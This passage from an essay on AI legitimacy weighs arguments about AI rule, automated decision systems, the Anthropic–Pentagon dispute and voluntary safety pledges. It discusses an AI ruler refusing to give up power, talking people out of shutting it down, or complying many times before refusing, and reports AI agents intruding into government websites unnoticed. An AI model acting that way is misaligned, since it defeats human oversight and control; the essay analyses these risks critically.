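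This seems right about the program, but it does not excuse the people who installed it. The Robodebt software owed nobody anything, but its victims could still hold the government responsible. Landru would be a harder case because nobody would still be in charge of it. If it could owe duties, people could judge it by the standards for human rulers. Otherwise, nobody would owe the public an account of how the country was run. Even Hobbes's sovereign, who could do his subjects no injustice, had to answer to God. The absence of anyone accountable might be one of the new grounds Volkov asks for.

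*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* suggests another, arguing that a chain of authorisation has to end with a human decision-maker because authorising is something people do with one another. The referendum would meet this condition at first, but after 62 years the chain would end with people who have died. The paper also argues that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents people from challenging it in future, which would count against the second referendum from the day of the vote.

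### When the ruler is far more able

Rost considers an arrangement much more cautious than Landru. A superintelligent system would have one limited task, such as checking that countries kept a treaty. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve the system, and its mandate would need regular renewal. Even assuming that the system would try to do its job, Rost finds that it fails four of his six tests for good government, for reasons that better technology alone would not remove.

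His explanation is that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators who cannot follow a central banker's reasoning can still look at the inflation figures, consult an economist or appoint someone else, and one check can work when another fails. Every check on a superintelligence would depend on people's ability to judge its work, so all of them could fail together. Three checks that each miss one abuse in five will together miss fewer than one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in five if they all miss the same abuses.

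Rost also describes how the limits on such a system would weaken. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well. In a crisis it would exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards, and few problems would stay within its domain. A country could end up with a ruler it could not remove, even if it had never held Landru's second referendum.

Unequal ability does not by itself make a ruler impossible to remove. Prison guards can hold a genius, and an engineer who does not understand an AI's reasoning can still cut the power to its data centre. Rost's argument is stronger where people cannot tell when to cut the power, or where the AI could talk the engineer out of it. A fixed term would make the decision easier, because the AI's mandate would end unless people renewed it, and they would not have to prove that it had failed. But a fixed term would still depend on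 the AI actually giving up power when the term ended.

### The right to revoke and the power to do it

A power is revocable, as the term is used here, if the people who granted it can take it back in practice. In 1989 East Germans had no lawful way to vote the ruling party out, but huge crowds marched, the soldiers did not fire, and the party gave way. Voters under an AI might have a constitution that let them dismiss it by a simple majority but no means of removing it. Rost argues that a formal override is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it.

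Rousseau denied that force decides who has the right to rule, and this argument does not imply that it does. If a ruler's right comes from the people's authorisation, it lasts only as long as they go on giving it. Their silence counts as authorisation only if objecting could make a difference, and that depends on who controls the weapons, the power stations and the data centres. An AI that controlled all of these would gain no right from them, and it would lose the right the vote might have given it. Raz thought that a ruler needs some power to have authority, but if authority depends on authorisation, a ruler with too much power can also lack it.

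On a functional argument like Buchanan's, Landru might still have a liberty to rule, with or without a switch, if nothing else could protect people's basic rights, but the referendum would add nothing to that justification.

A harder objection is that every democracy already relies on someone's willingness to give up power. When a president loses an election, the army could keep her in office. An AI that always accepted dismissal because it thought it should might seem no more dangerous than a loyal army, and Rost leaves open the possibility that a very capable AI would come to think this. But soldiers can refuse orders, as the KGB officers did in 1991, and The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on its officials having a similar ability to resist from within. Copies of a single AI would probably all make the same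 choice, and if they chose to stay, nobody else could remove them.

People could keep some real power over an AI if separate human institutions controlled its electricity, its chips and the country's weapons. Human officials could also govern without it for a month every few years, so that they did not forget how. If the AI governed much better than the officials did, the country would be governed much worse during those months. The rehearsals would also be weaker evidence than people might hope that the AI would give up power when told to, since an AI that meant to stay in power could step aside many times before it refused.

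## How arguments about technology slip from power to right

People who build or defend powerful AI systems rarely say that a system's power alone gives anyone the right to rule. They usually start from a more respectable fact, such as the public's trust in the system or its record of good decisions. But an argument from such a fact to a right needs another premise, which people often leave out. The table supplies the missing premise in six of these arguments, the last of which goes from right to power instead.

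| What people say | What they leave out | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The public accepts the system | Whatever the public thinks rightful is rightful | Its operator has a right to decide |
| The system decides accurately and fairly | Whoever decides best is entitled to decide | Its operator has a right to decide |
| A great many people use the system | Anyone who uses a thing agrees to the power of whoever runs it | Its users have consented |
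| Somebody will build the system whatever we do | Nobody does wrong by doing what would have happened anyway | We may build it |
| A company owns or controls the system | Whoever controls a tool may make the public decisions that depend on it | The company may govern through it |
| The system has no right to rule, or the government has legal authority over it | Power and right always go together | The system has no power, or the government controls it |

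### Acceptance and accuracy

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) found the arguments from acceptance and accuracy in academic writing about automated decision systems, which help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. They picked works to discuss rather than searching the field systematically, so they can show that scholars make these mistakes but not how often.

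Stone and Mittelstadt quote the researcher danah boyd on legitimacy as acceptance. She wrote that the legitimacy of data "comes from a belief" that the data are sound and fit for use. Another article they cite defines legitimacy as a judgement about whether a company's actions suit the values of its society. Defining legitimacy this way is not itself a mistake, since Weber used the word in much the same way and Tyler measured such beliefs. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that they often cannot tell whether a writer is only studying public beliefs, is confusing them with an actual right, or thinks there is no right beyond the beliefs. A researcher can properly report that patients trust a diagnostic program, but a hospital would be mistaken to cite her finding to show that it was entitled to use the program on them.

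The public can be badly wrong about who deserves its trust. Volkswagen had a good reputation until 2015, when regulators revealed that it had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more errors of this kind with automated systems, because people stop questioning things they use every day, tend to think computers are objective, and often cannot find out how a company's software works. These factors can raise trust in a system without giving its operator a better claim to use it.

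People's acceptance of a system can still be evidence that it has a right to rule if they know what it does, can object without much trouble, and would continue to accept it if they understood how they came to do so. Most of the Europeans who in 2021 favoured giving parliamentary seats to an AI probably did not know what such a system would do.

The argument from accuracy is harder to attribute to anyone. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss four works that tie legitimacy to accuracy, fairness, efficiency or expertise. In one, the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that government agencies undermine the case for their delegated powers when they rely on error-prone systems they do not understand. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that readers will conclude that an agency with an accurate system it did understand would be entitled to its power. That does not follow from what Calo and Citron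 wrote, just as saying that people with poor eyesight should not drive does not imply that good eyesight can replace a licence. Another of the four works says explicitly that accuracy and fairness are necessary but not sufficient.

Still, a long argument about fairness can distract from the question of who should decide. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made the program, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

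Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. A program labels 64 people in the first group high-risk, 48 of them correctly, and 32 in the second, 24 of them correctly. In each group, 75 per cent of its high-risk labels are correct. But it has wrongly labelled 16 of the 40 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 40 per cent, and only 8 of the 70 in the second, or about 11 per cent. When groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic program can be equally fair by all these measures, so somebody has to choose among them. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Northpointe had gained an influence over pretrial detention that used to belong to the state. Even if everyone thought its score was fair, that would not explain why a company should make that choice.

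Stone and Mittelstadt imagine someone who would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does, to show that this ability doesn't entitle them to manage it. Thinking that it does would be Estlund's expert/boss fallacy again. The example is less decisive than it looks, because Raz's independence condition may already leave people in charge of their own money. Bail doesn't raise this problem, because nobody is entitled to decide their own bail.

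In a better example, they ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide whether a defendant gets bail. If Joe judged risk better, that would be a good reason to appoint him, but no jailer should act on his rulings until someone with the power to appoint him had done so. So accuracy and fairness can usually do no more than help someone who already has a right to decide. A magistrate may use a good system, and she might lose her right to decide if she insisted on using a bad one.

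### Borrowing from theories of the state

Stone and Mittelstadt think that an automated system needs a new justification only when it gives power to somebody new, as it did with Northpointe, or changes the power that somebody already had. An employer who already has the right to choose whom to hire needs no new justification to sort the applications with software. They then try three theories that philosophers developed for the state, and find problems with all of them.

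Consent usually fails because people do not know enough about these systems and cannot avoid them. The American philosopher John Rawls's theory of public reason asks less of each person. It holds that power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable citizen would reject, and that citizens should defend those essentials with reasons they can all share. Such reasons may support free speech and equal votes, but they will not settle how many harmless people a court may detain to keep one dangerous person off the streets, because reasonable people disagree about that. Rawls never meant them to settle most such questions. Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions, for systems so important that they have become part of society's basic structure and for groups, such as some professions, whose members already agree on a great deal.

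Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which aims to give everyone equal influence over who has power. They answer an obvious objection, that voters know little about machine learning, by arguing that voters and legislators can leave technical choices to experts, much as a parliament decides who may sell insurance and on what conditions but does not set premiums. Another objection is that rich people have more influence than poor people in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees.

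The conclusion that theories of the state are "ill-suited" to automated systems seems a little too strong, because their best answer is to let the state authorise the systems. That answer works quite well for a risk score used by one state's courts, but much less well when a company runs the same model in a hundred countries, since no single electorate can authorise it for all of them.

Of the later work, Abiri's 2026 account is close to what Stone and Mittelstadt wanted, since it treats accuracy as only one of several sources of legitimacy. Volkov argued in 2025 that the standards for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms. That does not answer Stone and Mittelstadt's question, because they ask what entitles the people who control a system to their power.

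### Use and consent

Software companies have argued that people consent to terms of service by using the service, much as Locke argued that people consent to a government by using its highways. In 2002 a US federal appeals court held that people who downloaded a free program from Netscape had not, just by doing so, agreed to licence terms that required them to take disputes to arbitration. They would have seen a reference to the terms only by scrolling down past the download button.

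Netscape's users could have done without the program, but Stone and Mittelstadt describe several cases in which people cannot avoid an automated system. A defendant cannot pick a court that does not use risk scores. A borrower may find that every lender relies on software. A school that admits children without an algorithm may be too far away for a family to reach. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so their use of a system is the weakest evidence that they agreed to it.

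A system can also affect people who never use it, and other people's use of it is not evidence that they consent. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. A company could not rebut this charge by counting its customers. If the danger is real, it threatens people who have never used a chatbot, and customers who pay for help with their spreadsheets have not agreed to it either.

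Someone who uses a system consents to particular terms if she knew them and could reasonably have refused. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can work where little is at stake, as it might with an app that recommends music. Her consent would allow the company to do what she agreed to, such as keeping a record of the songs she plays. The company would need a much broader agreement from her to have a right to govern her, and it would need her neighbours' own agreement to have a right to govern them.

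### What would have happened anyway

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, lectured at Harvard on what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus" that AI will exceed human intelligence and increasingly take over running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation that people in the industry share this view because they sense it is "inevitable", not because they agree it is good. Ball said he despises the consensus. In November OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views are his own.

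Ball thinks that believers in the consensus have overestimated how fast AI will displace people. He argued that if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is good evidence about the pace of change but weaker evidence about where it will end, since jobs could still disappear later.

Once people believe nothing can stop a technology, they see little point in asking whether anyone has the right to build it. They rarely state that whatever is inevitable is permitted, and he does not accuse anyone of concluding this. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability a "powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a version closer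 to a claim to power, in which technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect everyone from it.

If something is inevitable, nobody has a duty to prevent it, but people who take part in it are still responsible for what they do. When a crowd is certain to loot a shop, a passer-by who cannot stop it has done nothing wrong, but a man who carries off a television has stolen it, even though somebody else would have taken it a minute later.

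When people at AI companies predict that superintelligence is inevitable, they are also partly predicting their own choices. Each company may think it is inevitable because the others will build it. The Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes an earlier essay in which Ball wrote that there is no "we" who decides where AI is going, and that history "does not unfold by show of hands". That is largely true of humanity as a whole, but company boards do make decisions by voting.

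In a better version of the argument, someone may do what others would otherwise have done if this makes the result less bad and wrongs nobody. George, who took the job at the Nazis' weapons factory to slow production, could defend himself this way. An AI company could say that it is more careful than its rivals, but it would also have to show that its entry into the race had not sped them up. Even if it could show both, it would be permitted to build a system but would still have no right to govern anyone with it.

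Ball conceded that he might be wrong about the future. If autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, he said, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window". He may mean only that institutions that depend on human workers and owners would stop functioning, which is possible. But it would be a mistake to conclude that people had lost their right to govern themselves because AI companies had outcompeted them.

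### Owning a system and governing through it

A company that owns an AI model can often decide what other people, including those in government, may do with it. In 2026 this led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the dispute began with a 2024 contract, in which Anthropic let the department use Claude for classified work but restricted several uses. The two restrictions that caused the dispute covered mass surveillance within the United States and weapons that find, track and kill people without any human involvement.

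Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court's opinion, reports that the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

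Anthropic sued in two courts. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports the company's claim that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing and could do the same to any contractor whose views it disliked. The government rejected all restrictions, citing national security. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses.

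The two courts ruled differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and set aside a designation in August, writing of the evidence for them that "the record is slim". In Washington, three appeals judges declined in April to suspend another designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

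On 25 September the same judges upheld that designation by two to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk of the kind the law covers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at an earlier hearing Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The rulings do not contradict each other because the designations had separate legal bases, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

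These rulings were about the department's legal powers to exclude a supplier. They did not settle who should decide how the military uses AI, and both sides have a good claim there that is easy to stretch too far. A company that owns a building may refuse to rent it to a court, but it may not decide the verdicts if the court moves in. Anthropic was more like a landlord who rents out the building on condition that no secret trials take place there. This seems acceptable as long as the court can find other premises. If it were the only suitable building in the country, the condition would in effect be a law against secret trials, which a landlord has no right to make even though it might be an excellent law.

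So an owner may choose the terms on which it supplies a system if the government can reasonably manage without it. Thayer's objection becomes stronger as the military depends more on a model, particularly if the supplier could change or withdraw it during an operation. In February the department could still buy models from other companies. Limits on surveillance should in any case come from Congress, whose laws would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

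The government could make a similar mistake in reverse by assuming that its right to decide how the country fights gives it a right to a particular company's help. It is entitled to stop buying Claude without anyone's permission, and it may reasonably keep a model it distrusts out of its contractors' military work. But it is much harder to justify, on the same grounds, forbidding an aircraft parts maker from using Claude for its payroll.

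### Authority without control

People can also mistake a lack of right for a lack of power. Diella had no legal power over Albania's contracts, but it could have decided in practice who got them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think AI policymakers generally make a related mistake. Because policymakers regard AI as a tool, they look for power only in the people and companies that use it. Yet some systems already screen job applicants, approve loans and make trades with very little human involvement. The paper calls such systems "de facto centers of power" and treats them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This classification is based on what the systems do and does not make them persons.

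That correction is useful, but it could lead to the opposite mistake. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors propose checks and balances among all four actors. Courts may check a government because a constitution authorizes them to. An AI system's great influence over who gets a loan is a reason for somebody to check the system, but it gives the system no right to check anybody else. Because the system lacks any right, nobody has a duty to treat its judgement as binding, though that may not help an applicant whose bank always does.

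The other version of the mistake is to assume that whoever has authority is in control. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met AI executives at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Trump compared the plan to a constitution. He said that he had signed it "as president" and that it was "a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026).

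*Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the pledge's commitments are not legally enforceable, although the government might later turn them into laws or regulations. "They're going to police themselves," Trump said. A constitution usually sets up courts and other bodies that can act against people who break it. In a critical account, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) says that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports or be able to punish anyone. The reports go to an independent committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said would be each company's own board.

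"Morally binding" may still be accurate. A promise creates a duty whether or not anyone can enforce it, and a company that promised to hire an auditor and did not would have broken its word. Employees and journalists could hold the promise against it. But the duty protects the public only if the company can do what it has promised, and even a sincere company cannot reliably prevent what it does not notice. Görgen reports that in the middle of the year OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed.

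Legal authority has the same limitation. Congress could make every one of these commitments law, but the government would control the companies' systems only if it could find out what the systems were doing and the companies could stop them.

### Rights that nobody can enforce

A realist might reply that talk of right is pointless when nobody can enforce it. The Athenian envoys said much the same to the Melians, and Hobbes would not have expected much of the White House commitments, because they are not backed by force. On this view, people who want protection from powerful AI should study who controls the chips, the power stations and the army, and leave questions of legitimacy to philosophers.

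The realist is correct that a right does not protect anyone by itself, and people who write declarations of principle often forget this. But enforcement depends partly on what people believe about right. Judge Lin has no soldiers, yet when she ruled against the most powerful military in the world in March, the administration appealed rather than defy her. The realist can say that it only wanted to avoid the consequences of defiance, but those consequences would have been serious largely because many officials and voters believe that the government ought to obey court orders.

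Unenforced rights can also matter later. In 2017 no court was protecting most of the people who received unlawful Robodebt demands, but the government later had to refund their money because it had never been entitled to it. A realist might say that their right to the money began only in 2020, when the government had to pay it back, but then there would have been nothing to refund.

Somebody also has to decide what to enforce. If Congress considered turning the White House commitments into law, its members would have to decide how much of a company's research the public may control and who should see the audits. Knowing who was strongest would not answer either question. The realist who advises citizens to gain control of the chips also has to explain why citizens should have them rather than the company or a general.

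The reply is strongest in the case of a ruler that needs nobody's cooperation and will never lose power. If such a ruler governed through loyal machines, its subjects could be correct that it had no authority over them, but this would not change what it did. They would not have to believe its propaganda or feel guilty for disobeying it, but that is little consolation. Claims about right have far more effect while AI companies still depend on employees who can resign, customers who can leave and governments that can refuse them permission to build.
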